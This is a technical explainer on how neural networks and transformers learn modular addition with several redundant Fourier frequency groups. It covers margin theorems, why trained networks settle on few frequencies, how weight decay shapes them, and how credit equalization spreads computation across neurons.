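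Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem from adding two numbers to adding any number. The best network again uses every frequency, but the number of neurons in the construction grows quickly, from 8 per frequency for two numbers to 128 for four. They trained a network of that size (2,944 neurons) to add four numbers modulo 47, and its neurons spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

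It is less clear how far the theorem applies to ordinary training. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier result that the best solution under cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the weights approaches the maximum margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. But training may stop at a worse solution. In their experiments modulo 71, squaring networks trained with the matching penalty did approach the predicted margin and contained all the frequencies.

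Ordinary weight decay penalizes squares instead of cubes. This would suit ReLU neurons, whose output becomes four times as large when their weights double, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The optimizer also matters. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites analyses in which AdamW, the optimizer used in many of these experiments, favours solutions with a large margin relative to their largest single weight. The theorem identifies the best arrangement under one particular limit on the weights, and fewer frequencies may be better under another.

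### How many random frequencies are enough?

McCracken and colleagues ask what a network can achieve with fewer frequencies. Their Theorem 4.7 assumes that the network picks *m* frequencies at random and that all the waves have height 1. It involves two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, δ, is the size of the required margin as a share of the right answer's score, *m*. The second, ρ, is the required probability that a random choice of frequencies achieves this margin. The theorem says that if

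*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every rival by more than δ*m*. The modulus appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 100 possible answers to 10,000 therefore only about doubles the number of groups needed. A corollary follows: a number of groups proportional to log *n* gives a margin proportional to log *n*.

The proof begins with a single rival, *d* places from the right answer. The rival trails the right answer by the sum of 1 − cos(2π*fd*/*n*) over all the groups. If *x* is the distance from *fd*/*n* to the nearest whole number, each term is approximately 2π²*x*² when *x* is small. So the gap is small only if *fd*/*n* is close to a whole number for every group.

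The next step turns this coincidence into geometry. The *m* fractions *f*/*n* are the coordinates of a point in an *m*-dimensional cube, and a random choice of frequencies is a random point. For each *d*, the points that let the rival come too close fill small balls around a regular grid. A larger *d* has more balls, *d*^*m* of them, but each has a radius only 1/*d* as large, so their total volume is the same for every *d*. Adding up the volumes for all *n*/2 distances gives a limit on the probability that the choice fails:

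probability of failure ≲ (*n*/2) · (*e*δ/π)^(*m*/2)

Each additional group multiplies this limit by √(*e*δ/π), which is 0.37 for δ = 0.156. The limit shrinks exponentially with *m* but has to offset a factor of *n*, so the number of groups has to grow like log *n*.

### Testing the theorem

The first step approximates 1 − cos(2π*x*) by 2π²*x*², which is never smaller, so the proof overstates how far behind the rivals are. At *x* = ½ the approximation gives 4.9, while the true value is 2. The overstatement makes little difference when δ is small, since the rivals that could score too high are then those with small *x*. But the theorem allows any δ below 1, and it is false when δ is close to 1. With a million answers, δ = 0.99 and ρ = ½, the formula gives 179 groups. All rivals would then have to score below 1% of the maximum, but with random frequencies each rival has about a 40% chance of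 scoring more than that.

The number of groups needed grows like log *n* even without the approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, applies to the cosines directly and gives a failure probability of at most (*n*/2) · exp(−*m*(1 − δ)²/2). This bound requires more groups than the theorem does, but it holds for every δ below 1.

The groups in trained networks also have unequal heights. Sager and colleagues ranked the 15 frequencies of their modulo-31 networks by the strength of the first-layer weights and kept only some of them. Keeping the strongest preserved more accuracy than keeping the same number at random, for every number from 2 to 14 and in every training run. Unequal heights make a network behave as if it had fewer groups. Hoeffding's inequality then uses the square of the summed heights, divided by the sum of the squared heights,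 in place of *m*, so three groups with heights 4, 1 and 1 count as only 36/18 = 2.

Assuming that frequencies are chosen at random is pessimistic in some cases and optimistic in others. For a modulus of 13, the theorem with δ = 0.156 and ρ = ½ requires three groups and guarantees a margin of 0.47, but all 20 possible sets of three different frequencies have margins of at least 1.43. With a composite modulus, a set can fail completely. Frequencies 22 and 33 modulo 66 give a rival six places away the same score as the right answer, because 22 × 6 and 33 × 6 are both multiples of 66.

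McCracken and colleagues illustrate the theorem with δ = π/*e*³ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = ½, which reduce the condition to *m* > ln *n*. For a modulus of 91 this means more than 4.5 groups, which they note agrees with the number they found in trained networks. But they say it isn't clear which values of δ and ρ best describe a real network. Requiring 99% certainty instead of 50% would raise the threshold to 8.4 groups, and requiring δ = 0.5 would raise it to 10.8. The agreement is therefore weak evidence, and the logarithmic growth is the more meaningful prediction.

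### Why the waves must also grow

Softmax can give the right answer a low probability even when the margin is large by the theorem's standard. With ln 91 ≈ 4.5 groups of height 1, the guaranteed lead is 0.156 × 4.5, or about 0.7. If all 90 rivals trailed by that much, the right answer would have a probability of only 2%. Most rivals trail by much more, but for a typical choice of five random frequencies the probability is still only about one third.

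Each wrong answer receives at most *e*^(−margin) times the probability of the right answer. There are *n* − 1 wrong answers, so the margin must exceed ln *n* before this limit guarantees that they are unlikely as a whole. The corollary shows that each wrong answer's probability shrinks as the modulus grows, but it does little to limit their total probability. To guarantee the right answer a probability of 99% modulo 91, each of the five waves would need a height of about 12.

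Trained networks have tall waves. McCracken and colleagues measured an average margin of 2.82 in networks that had learned only one frequency, and larger margins in networks with more frequencies. Modulo 59, one of the moduli they used, a single wave of height 1 would have a margin of 0.006, so reaching 2.82 with one frequency would require a height of nearly 500.

In their study of group composition, which includes modular addition, He and colleagues analyse this growth separately. They first train the shapes of the waves with their size fixed, then freeze the shapes and train only one common scale. They prove that if the right answer already leads for every input, the scale grows at least as fast as the logarithm of training time, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to that time. The growth is slow because each increase in the margin leaves less loss to remove. Extra frequencies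 can widen the margin without making the weights larger.

### Groups that cancel each other's errors

The formula for *h*(*k*) also assumes every group has enough neurons to cancel its own unwanted terms. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested what happens when groups have too few. He built networks for addition modulo 97 by hand, spreading the neurons over all the frequencies and choosing their phases at random, separately for *a* and *b*. The table shows the average accuracy of 40 such networks with cosine-shaped weights at each size. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

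| Neurons | Accuracy with squaring | Accuracy with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.5% | 4.2% |
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

With squaring, a network of 64 neurons still answers 96% of the questions correctly, even though most frequencies have only one neuron, which cannot cancel anything within its group. Several groups together can make up for this incomplete cancellation because their useful terms all add up at the right answer, while their unwanted terms differ in frequency from group to group and so rarely add up at the same wrong answer.

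Swaroop also calculated that a single ReLU neuron is noisy, with an average contribution to the right answer's logit of 0.28 times its standard deviation. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of neurons, reaching about 2.2 with 64 neurons and 6.3 with 512.

Wang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with random phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as it gets wider, even if all its neurons share one nonzero frequency. But the network would have to be very wide, because the scores of neighbouring answers modulo 97 differ by only 0.2% of the wave's height, and a small leftover error is enough to give a wrong answer the highest score.

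### False peaks

So far every group has had the same strength for all inputs. When *a* and *b* share their input weights, this is no longer true, because a group with frequency *f* barely responds to some pairs. He and colleagues worked out what such a network does when it uses every frequency. Their Proposition 4.2 assumes squaring neurons with aligned phases, exactly *N* neurons for each frequency, balanced phases within each group, and the same scale *c* for every neuron. The logit of answer *k* is then

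(*cN*/2) · (−1 + (*n*/2)·[*k* = *a* + *b*] + (*n*/4)·[*k* = 2*a*] + (*n*/4)·[*k* = 2*b*])

Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo *n*, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary rivals all tie for the lowest value, as in the example with six frequencies, but two false peaks remain at 2*a* and 2*b*. The right answer leads the false peaks by *cNn*/8. If *a* = *b*, the false peaks coincide with the right answer, and its lead over the other rivals is four times as large.

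For 2 + 7 = 9 modulo 13, with *cN*/2 = 1, the right answer scores 5.5, the false peaks at 4 and 1 score 2.25, and the other ten answers score −1. The margin is 3.25, half of what the same six frequencies give without false peaks. The false peaks also lower the probability of the right answer from 0.98 to 0.92.

Using fewer frequencies shrinks the margin far more here. The next table gives the margin on the worst pair of inputs modulo 13, again with an average wave height of 1 for each group.

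| Frequencies | No false peaks | Shared input weights, worst inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| 1, 5 | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.29 | 0.23 |
| all six | 6.5 | 3.25 |

The worst input pairs for the first three rows are six places apart, such as 1 and 7. For these pairs, the wave of frequency 1 has a height of only 0.03, and frequencies 3 and 5 are also weak. The full set has no such weak pairs, because its total height is the same for every pair of different numbers.

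He and colleagues also varied the number of frequencies in the 128-neuron, modulo-23 networks they had used to test uneven phases. They kept the number and scale of the neurons fixed, so using more frequencies left fewer neurons for each. They averaged the losses over all possible frequency sets of each size.

| Number of frequencies | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
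| all 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

This is the most efficient use of a fixed number of neurons among the arrangements the researchers tried. Proposition 4.2 predicts a loss of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the network with all 11 frequencies, close to the measured value. With eight frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss across sets of frequencies was more than three times the average, so a few sets must have been much worse than the rest. The researchers set the weights themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that training would find the best arrangement. They also fixed the number and scale of the neurons, whereas a trained network can make the neurons of a few groups larger.

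### Adding logits means multiplying odds

Statistics also helps explain why several groups are so much better than one. The difference between two answers' logits is the natural logarithm of their odds, the ratio of their probabilities, so adding logits multiplies odds. Combining independent pieces of evidence with Bayes' rule also multiplies odds. Independent here means that once the true answer is known, one piece of evidence doesn't help predict another.

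Suppose a network has to decide between two answers that are equally likely at first, and each of its circuits favours the right one by 100 to 1, a logit difference of 4.6. With one circuit, the probability of error is about 1 in 100. With two independent circuits it is about 1 in 10,000, and with three it is about 1 in 1,000,000. Deleting one of the three would make an error a hundred times more likely, but the right answer would still be much more probable than the wrong one.

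Cosine waves fit this account surprisingly well. We can treat each group as measuring the angle of *a* + *b* on its own circle with a random error θ, whose probability is proportional to exp(κ cos θ). This is the von Mises distribution, the usual counterpart of the bell curve for angles, and a larger κ means a more precise measurement. The logarithm of the probability of a measurement, if *k* is the answer, is then a cosine wave of height κ plus a constant. If the errors of different groups are independent, a network that adds these waves is combining its evidence correctly under Bayes' rule.

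But a trained network with intact weights makes no random measurement errors, because the same input always produces the same waves. For a prime modulus, a single perfect wave already determines the answer. The height of a wave reflects how far training has reduced the loss, not uncertainty in the group's output. The only part of the statistical account that still applies is the question of whether different frequencies rank the wrong answers independently.

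In the modulo-13 example, the odds of the right answer against all the others are 1 to 12 with no groups. Frequency 1, at height 1, multiplies these odds by 2.4. Adding frequency 5 multiplies them by a further 2.7, adding frequency 3 by 3.0, and adding the remaining three by an average of 3.3 each. If the groups scored the rivals independently, each would multiply the odds by only 2.4. They do better because their scores for the rivals are negatively correlated, with a coefficient of −0.2 for every pair of frequencies. A wrong answer that scores well in one group therefore tends to score slightly below average in the others.

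However, a correlation averages over all the rivals, while the margin depends on the strongest one. Frequencies 1 and 2 have the same correlation as 1 and 5 but less than half the margin, because both waves are still high at the immediate neighbours of the right answer. As the waves grow taller, the strongest rival takes up a growing share of the remaining probability, so the choice of frequencies matters more.

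False peaks violate independence more seriously. When *a* and *b* share their input weights, every group gives extra points to the same two wrong answers, 2*a* and 2*b*, so these errors add up across groups. In the example of 2 + 7 with all six frequencies, the odds favor the right answer by 665 to 1 over each ordinary rival but only 26 to 1 over each false peak.

Damage to the weights can also cause errors that several groups share. If each frequency has its own neurons, a faulty output weight disturbs only one group's wave. In a network that first turns the numbers into learned embeddings, several groups may depend on the same embedding value, so one faulty value can disturb them all.

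## Why does training settle on several groups, and what sets their number?

Several groups give a wider margin than one, but this benefit doesn't explain how the groups arise, because training only moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss at that moment. In the simplest networks, each neuron's frequency depends mostly on its own random starting weights, so several groups would appear even if they had no benefit. It is harder to explain why there are so few groups. This process should produce nearly every possible frequency, yet many trained networks contain only a handful.

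### Competition inside a single neuron

Before training, a neuron's weights are random numbers. Any list of *n* numbers is a sum of cosine waves plus a constant, so a new neuron contains every frequency at once, each with its own random size and phase. For one of these frequencies, let *u* be the size of the neuron's input wave, *v* the size of its output wave, and *D* the mismatch between their phases. For squaring neurons with small starting weights, He and colleagues derive

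growth rate of *u* = 2*n* · *u* · *v* · cos *D*

growth rate of *v* = *n* · *u*² · cos *D*

Each of these equations involves only one frequency in one neuron, so each frequency in each neuron grows independently of the others. This holds while the weights are so small that the network still gives every answer nearly the same probability.

Larger waves grow faster. As the two sizes increase, *u* approaches √2 · *v*, and if the phases are aligned, *v* then grows at a rate of 2*n* · *v*², so a wave twice as large grows four times as fast. Suppose the largest wave in a neuron starts at size 1 and the next largest at 0.8. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 2.9, and when the first reaches 100, the second is only at 3.8. The neuron therefore ends up with essentially one frequency. Phases also matter, because badly aligned waves shrink at first.

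He and colleagues call this the lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which wave wins. They prove that if all the waves in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch wins with high probability. In their later study of group composition, they instead start all the waves with aligned phases and prove that the largest one wins, though it takes longer when the second largest is closer in size. Neither proof covers a start in which sizes and phases both vary, as they do in practice, but simulations in the earlier paper show that a larger size and a smaller mismatch both help a wave win.

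Random starting weights favour no frequency, so each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of them. The group composition study proves that the neurons of a very wide network spread evenly over all the frequencies. In an experiment with 1,024 neurons and addition modulo 15, all seven frequencies had groups of nearly the same size. A modulus of 113 allows 56 frequencies. If each of 512 neurons ended up with one of them at random, the chance that at least one frequency was missing would be about 0.6%.

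When the modulus is prime, all frequencies in modular addition are equally useful on their own, so the task can't show whether a frequency wins because of its starting size or because it lowers the loss more. Tasks in which the order of the inputs matters, such as combining two rearrangements of four objects, can separate the two explanations. In these tasks, the counterparts of frequencies are blocks of numbers called irreducible representations, which come in different sizes. A neuron could lower the loss more at this stage by using a small block, but He and colleagues found that neurons settled on large blocks more often. They attribute this to the larger share that large blocks have in the random starting weights. This suggests that the starting weights matter more than how much a block eventually lowers the loss, although the researchers have not proved how often each block wins.

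### Far fewer groups than the lottery predicts

Some networks learn nearly every frequency. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one layer of 1,024 neurons on moduli from 59 to 66, using one-hot inputs. A one-hot input has one position per number, with a 1 at the number shown and 0 everywhere else. These networks learned about *n*/2 frequencies, the maximum for modulus *n*. When the researchers added a trainable embedding or a second layer of neurons, the networks learned far fewer frequencies. This explains why earlier studies of transformers, which have embeddings, found only three to seven.

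A lack of space in the embedding can't explain the drop. Each frequency needs two embedding dimensions, one for a cosine and one for a sine. The embeddings had 128 dimensions, and all 29 frequencies available with a modulus of 59 would take up only 58.

McCracken and colleagues trained networks with trainable embeddings on moduli from 3 to 4,999 for networks without attention and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers. The number of frequencies grew with the modulus, closely following a logarithmic curve for both prime and composite moduli. With a modulus of 4,999, the lottery alone could produce up to 2,499 groups, while the natural logarithm of 4,999 is only about 8.5.

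Other settings changed along with the modulus in this experiment. In the networks without attention, weight decay was 10,000 times weaker for the largest modulus than for the smallest, the learning rate was 100 times lower, and the number of neurons was always eight times the modulus. The researchers report that training settings can shift the average number of frequencies, so the exact curve may partly reflect these choices. But the gap between a handful of groups and thousands is too large for these choices to put in doubt.

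The effect of width also contradicts the simple lottery. With more neurons, each frequency is more likely to win in at least one, so the number of groups should rise until every frequency is present. McCracken and colleagues increased the width from 128 neurons to about 8,200 for a modulus of 91 and found fewer frequencies on average. Adding layers reduced the number slightly further. They say they don't fully understand the effect of width, and they don't know why the number of groups switches from about *n*/2 to about log *n*.

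The proofs by He and colleagues don't resolve this. They cover networks with one layer of squaring neurons and one-hot inputs, trained on every possible question without weight decay, conditions under which nearly all frequencies should appear. Their theory leaves open the case of training on only part of the data, which is where grokking occurs.

### Related frequencies avoid each other

If neurons never influenced each other, knowing that a network had learned one frequency would not help predict which others it had learned. McCracken and colleagues trained 100,000 networks from different random starts for each of the moduli 89 and 91 and counted the frequencies they learned. Each frequency appeared in about 10,000 of the 100,000 runs. A modulus of 91 allows 45 frequencies, so those networks learned about 4.5 on average.

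The even distribution is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. With a prime modulus such as 89, renumbering the inputs and outputs can turn any frequency into any other, so almost any training method that starts from random weights would produce all frequencies equally often. The result for 91 is more informative, because a frequency such as 7 shares a factor with the modulus, and renumbering cannot turn it into frequency 1. Frequency 7 was still no more common than frequency 1, in contrast to the results for 66.

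The pattern of pairs gives more evidence of how groups interact. Modulo 91, networks with frequency 2 were less likely to contain 1 or 4, and networks with frequency 7 were less likely to contain 14 or 42. In each case, one frequency is double the other, if 7 and −7 are counted as the same frequency because they give the same cosine. (McCracken and colleagues print 43 instead of 42, but they say its double is −7 modulo 91, which is true only of 42.)

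McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which fails when the divisors share a factor. Two related frequencies give high scores to some of the same wrong answers, as frequencies 1 and 2 did in the modulus-13 example. With waves of height 1, frequency 1 has these margins when combined with each possible partner:

| Partner of frequency 1 | Relation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
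| 2 or 6 | double or half | 0.55 |
| 3 or 4 | triple or a third | 0.99 |
| 5 | neither | 1.31 |

(Frequency 6 counts as half of 1 because its double, 12, equals −1 modulo 13.) So the pairs that trained networks tend to avoid are the ones with the smallest margin.

Independent lotteries inside neurons can't make the groups avoid each other's doubles and halves, so the groups must affect each other through the loss at some point in training. But this avoidance is too weak to explain why there are so few groups. Each frequency has only one double and one half, so five groups make at most ten others less likely and leave about 30 unaffected. The fine-tuning neurons, which mix several frequencies, show the opposite tendency. Among them, multiples of 5 are more common when frequency 15 is present.

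### A new group or a taller wave

Weight decay also makes groups affect each other, because it penalizes large weights in all of them. A network can widen its margin by adding a group or by enlarging an existing one, and these may require different amounts of weight.

This way of comparing circuits comes from research on grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines a circuit as efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. The cross-entropy loss pushes up the logits of every accurate circuit, while weight decay pulls down its weights. For an efficient circuit, the push is stronger and the pull weaker, so it ends up larger. The paper uses this to explain why a general method replaces memorization. The general method starts more slowly, but the weights it needs don't grow with the number of training examples, whereas a memorizing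 circuit has to store each new one.

If a network that has already learned the general method continues training on far fewer examples, memorizing becomes more efficient again, and accuracy on unseen questions falls back to a low level. The theory predicted this drop, and experiments confirmed it.

Their method of calculating the weight penalty can be extended to compare frequency groups, which they did not do. In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to the neurons' inputs), multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the logits by *c*^*L*, where *L* is the number of layers of weights. A wave of height *A* therefore needs weights proportional to *A*^(1/*L*). Weight decay acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so the penalty for the wave is proportional to *A*^(2/*L*).

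The next table uses this rule to compare ways of reaching a margin of 4 with a modulus of 13, assuming that all groups in a network have the same height and number of neurons. A group of height 1 has a cost of 1.

| Frequencies | Height of each wave | Cost if *L* = 2 | Cost if *L* = 3 | Cost if *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 10.7 | 5.9 |
| 1, 5 | 3.05 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.74 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
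| all six | 0.62 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

A single group is the least efficient option in every column because it needs a very tall wave to separate neighbouring answers. This fits McCracken and colleagues' finding that single-frequency networks appeared only at the extremes of the training settings they tried.

Beyond two groups, the result depends on *L*. With two layers of weights, every further group reduces the penalty, so using all six gives the lowest. With three layers, two groups have a slightly lower penalty than three or six, and with four layers they have a clearly lower one. This is because a wave's penalty rises more slowly than its height when *L* is greater than 2, so making an existing wave taller adds less to the total than starting a new one.

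This may help explain the switch that McCracken and colleagues observed. A network with one-hot inputs and one layer of neurons has two layers of weights. Adding an embedding or another layer of neurons gives it three, and these are the two changes that reduced the number of groups. The rule also suggests that the number of groups is close to log *n* for large moduli. With far fewer groups, some wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one, so the waves must be very tall. Once there are enough groups to prevent this, the margin grows roughly in proportion to their number, which is too slow for adding more groups to be worthwhile if *L* is 3 or more.

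This explanation is still a conjecture. It uses the margin in place of the full loss, and it identifies the optimal network, which training may not find. It also doesn't explain why wider networks learn fewer frequencies. One possible test is to train squaring networks with one-hot inputs under ordinary weight decay. Their logits grow with the cube of the weights, as in a three-layer ReLU network, so they should also end up with few groups.

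Varma and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simplified model in which two fixed circuits can contribute to the output. The best solution uses either both circuits or only the more efficient one, depending on how quickly the logits grow with the weights.

Weight decay has a more limited effect when observed during training. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the questions modulo 23 and tracked the frequencies inside its neurons. By step 2,200, the network had memorized its training examples, and each neuron they displayed had a leading frequency with traces of others. Weight decay then removed these traces. This doesn't reduce the number of groups, because a frequency removed from one neuron may be the leading frequency in another.

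### Raising the logits without learning new circuits

Without weight decay, a network that answers every training question correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its existing circuits, which also weakens the gradient that could build new ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that answer, minus 1 if the answer is right. The gradient that could strengthen a new frequency is therefore about as large as the total probability the network still gives to wrong answers. In a network with a modulus of 13 that has learned only frequency 1, this probability is about 1.3% at a margin of 5. Doubling the height of the wave raises the margin to 10 and reduces the probability to 0.009%, so the gradient for a second frequency becomes about 150 times weaker. Learning a new circuit then takes much longer with plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam partly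 compensate by scaling up their steps when gradients are small.

Weight decay limits this growth, so the wrong answers keep some probability and the network can keep learning. But it also pulls weak frequencies that might become new groups toward zero. In the growth equations for squaring neurons, the push on a frequency's input wave is proportional to *u* · *v*, while the pull of weight decay is proportional to *u* alone. If *v* is small enough, the pull is stronger and the frequency fades instead of forming a group.

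A network can keep reorganizing while its training loss hardly changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 ReLU networks on addition modulo 31, with weight decay on the output layer. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a period chosen in advance, every network answered all its training questions correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Yet accuracy on unseen questions rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of the neurons' activity that depended only on the sum *a* + *b* rose from about 2% to 12%.

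They also tested whether the neurons contained the general solution before the network's answers showed it. At intervals, they fitted a separate output layer to the training questions without installing it in the network. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions more than 3,000 updates before the network did. So part of the delay came from the output weights, which had not yet adjusted to the neurons.

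The training method limits what these results show about weight decay. Apart from the decay, each update had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights kept moving when ordinary gradient descent might nearly have stopped. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also did not count frequencies. Their experiments show that a network's circuits can still change while the loss is flat, but not whether new groups form during that time.

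### Does each extra group make the solution more complex?

We can also measure how much a group requires by counting the weights that have to be right, whatever the size of those weights. If every group added to this count, solutions with many groups would be harder to find by chance, which would work against redundancy.

The learning coefficient measures this. If a network's weights are chosen at random, there is some probability that the loss comes within a small distance of its best possible value. As that distance shrinks, the probability falls like a power of it, and the learning coefficient determines the exponent. A higher coefficient means that more weights, or combinations of weights, must take particular values. Weights that can change freely without affecting the loss don't add to the coefficient.

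Nobody can compute the learning coefficient directly for a network of realistic size. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a report on a hackathon project, estimates it by letting the weights of trained networks wander randomly around their final values and recording how much the loss rises. For networks that had learned modular addition, the coefficient grew almost linearly with the modulus. For networks of the same kind trained on random operations, which they could only memorize, it grew roughly with the square of the modulus, as did the number of facts to be stored.

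The number of groups had almost no effect on a network's coefficient. For the largest modulus, the networks had between four and seven groups, each with its own frequency, but the networks' coefficients were within about 10% of each other. If each group had added a fixed amount, a network with seven would have had a coefficient 75% higher than one with four.

The project's explanation is that the weights can wander without preserving every circuit. As long as one circuit or a small set of them stays intact, the network remains close to a good solution while the others drift. The coefficient was about twice the theoretical value for a single circuit, which could mean that two circuits had to stay intact. By this measure, the remaining circuits add almost nothing to the solution's complexity.

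The project report acknowledges a weakness in this account. A network with several circuits has a much lower loss than you would expect from the circuits' separate performance, so letting some of them drift raises the loss. How much this matters depends on how large a rise the measurement tolerates.

The measurements therefore provide no evidence that extra groups have this drawback, at least for the training settings used. The project report does predict it under strong weight decay, when each circuit is small, with the coefficient growing in proportion to the number of circuits. That prediction comes from what the report calls a simplistic statistical model, and the project did not test it. For now, the better-supported drawback of an additional group is the size of the weights it needs.

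## What decides how many neurons carry the same computation, and what does the spread buy?

A frequency group can produce the same wave with a few neurons that have large weights or many that have small ones. He and colleagues showed that a group needs several phases for its unwanted terms to cancel, but this sets only a minimum number of neurons. Sager and colleagues investigated what determines the number above that minimum. By changing only how training treats each neuron's gradient, they raised the share of a layer's neurons in use from about 60% to 99%.

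Their main experiments use networks that learn addition modulo 31, with one-hot inputs and two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. They trained the networks on 60% of the 961 possible questions, using the optimizer Adam with weight decay, and tested them on the rest. The networks grokked, answering every training question correctly after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data) but needing 1,250 to 1,500 to reach 95% accuracy on unseen questions. The measurements below concern the first hidden layer.

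### The participation ratio

To count the neurons in use, Sager and colleagues take the size *a* of each neuron's outgoing weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a layer of *N* neurons, they then calculate

participation ratio = (sum of *a*)² / (*N* · sum of *a*²)

Multiplying the ratio by *N* gives the effective number of neurons. Four neurons could give these results:

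| Sizes of outgoing weights | Participation ratio | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The networks trained in the ordinary way had a ratio of 0.60, or about 154 effective neurons out of 256. Part of the shortfall comes from about 84 nearly unused neurons. The rest comes from differences in size among the other 172, which have a ratio of 0.89 among themselves.

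Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the ratio but not the network's answers, so Sager and colleagues added two measures that this rescaling doesn't affect. The first is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights multiplied by its average output. The second is how much the right answer's logit changes when that neuron alone is deleted.

### Equalizing the gradients

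A neuron's gradient lists how strongly the loss responds to a change in each of its incoming weights. Sager and colleagues call the gradient's size the neuron's credit. With ordinary training, some neurons receive much less credit than others, and those neurons end up with small outgoing weights. To test whether the unequal credit causes this, they changed the sizes of the gradients but not their directions. If **g** is a neuron's gradient, |**g**| its size and *M* the average size in the layer, the new gradient is

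(**g** / |**g**|) · ((1 − β) · |**g**| + β · *M*)

Credit equalization moves the sizes of neurons' gradients toward their average. The number β sets its strength, from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for complete equality. If two neurons have gradients of size 3 and 1, the average is 2, so the new sizes are 2.5 and 1.5 with β = 0.5, and both are 2 with β = 1.

| | Ordinary training | Full equalization |
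|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Effective neurons | 154 | 254 |
| Ratio weighted by neurons' outputs | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Ratio from deleting single neurons | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on unseen questions | 0.998 | 0.976 |

The loss in accuracy amounts to about nine wrong answers among 384 unseen questions, compared with about one before equalization. Networks can spread the computation without this loss, since both kinds reached an accuracy of 0.998 in layers of 2,048 neurons. The difference in spread is also much larger at that width, with 332 effective neurons after ordinary training and 2,046 after equalization. In layers of 32 neurons there is almost no difference, because both kinds of network use nearly all the neurons.

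The neurons that end up unused are in use at first. When an ordinary network has just memorized its training questions, its participation ratio is still 0.997. The ratio falls to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time the network generalizes, and changes little afterwards. This concentration is reversible. When Sager and colleagues switched a trained network to full equalization, its ratio rose above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed above 0.98. Switching an equalized network back to ordinary training lowered the ratio much more slowly, and it was still falling after 30,000 epochs.

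### Is it still the same algorithm?

Both kinds of network add numbers with cosine waves. Sager and colleagues fitted a sum of such waves to the logits on the training questions, and this sum alone gave the correct answer to every unseen question. The full equalized networks got some unseen questions wrong, so their errors must come from the part of the logits that the fitted sum does not include.

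That part is large, because the waves account for only 57% of the variation in the logits after ordinary training and 42% after equalization, far less than the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. In the ordinary networks, the remainder varies considerably between training runs, so it gives little sign of a second shared method. Equalized networks also rely on more frequencies. With only the six strongest, their accuracy was 69%, compared with 86% for ordinary networks. "The same algorithm" therefore means the same type of computation, with the frequencies in different proportions. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that networks that grokked learned the same features as networks that generalized without delay, but encoded them with different efficiency.

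### Why some neurons fade

Sager and colleagues propose that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient. In their main experiments, that part is coupled weight decay, also called L2 regularization, which adds a fraction of each weight to the gradient. Adam then divides the sum by a running estimate of its size, so large and small sums produce steps of about the same length.

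Suppose the decay term is 0.001 for each of two weights, while the loss contributes 0.01 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Decay makes up about 9% of the first weight's total gradient and 91% of the second's. Adam moves both weights at about the same speed, so the second weight mostly shrinks.

Earlier work on image networks found a similar pattern. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) counted the filters (the counterparts of neurons in such networks) that never responded to any training image. For a task with ten types of image, about 70% were inactive after training with Adam and coupled decay, compared with 40% with decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step after Adam's scaling. With a hundred types, 47% were inactive with coupled decay and 3% with decoupled decay. The researchers suggested that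 filters responding to few images rarely receive a gradient, while the decay acts on them at every step. *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) analyses such rarely active neurons mathematically and finds that coupled decay shrinks their weights faster under Adam than under gradient descent with momentum.

Credit equalization changes both the size of a neuron's gradient and the gradient's ratio to the decay. To separate these effects, Sager and colleagues calculated the factor by which equalization would multiply each neuron's gradient and applied that factor in different places.

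| What they rescaled | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.606 | 84 | 0.995 |
| the gradient | 0.993 | 0 | 0.976 |
| the decay, by the inverse factor | 0.993 | 0 | 0.979 |
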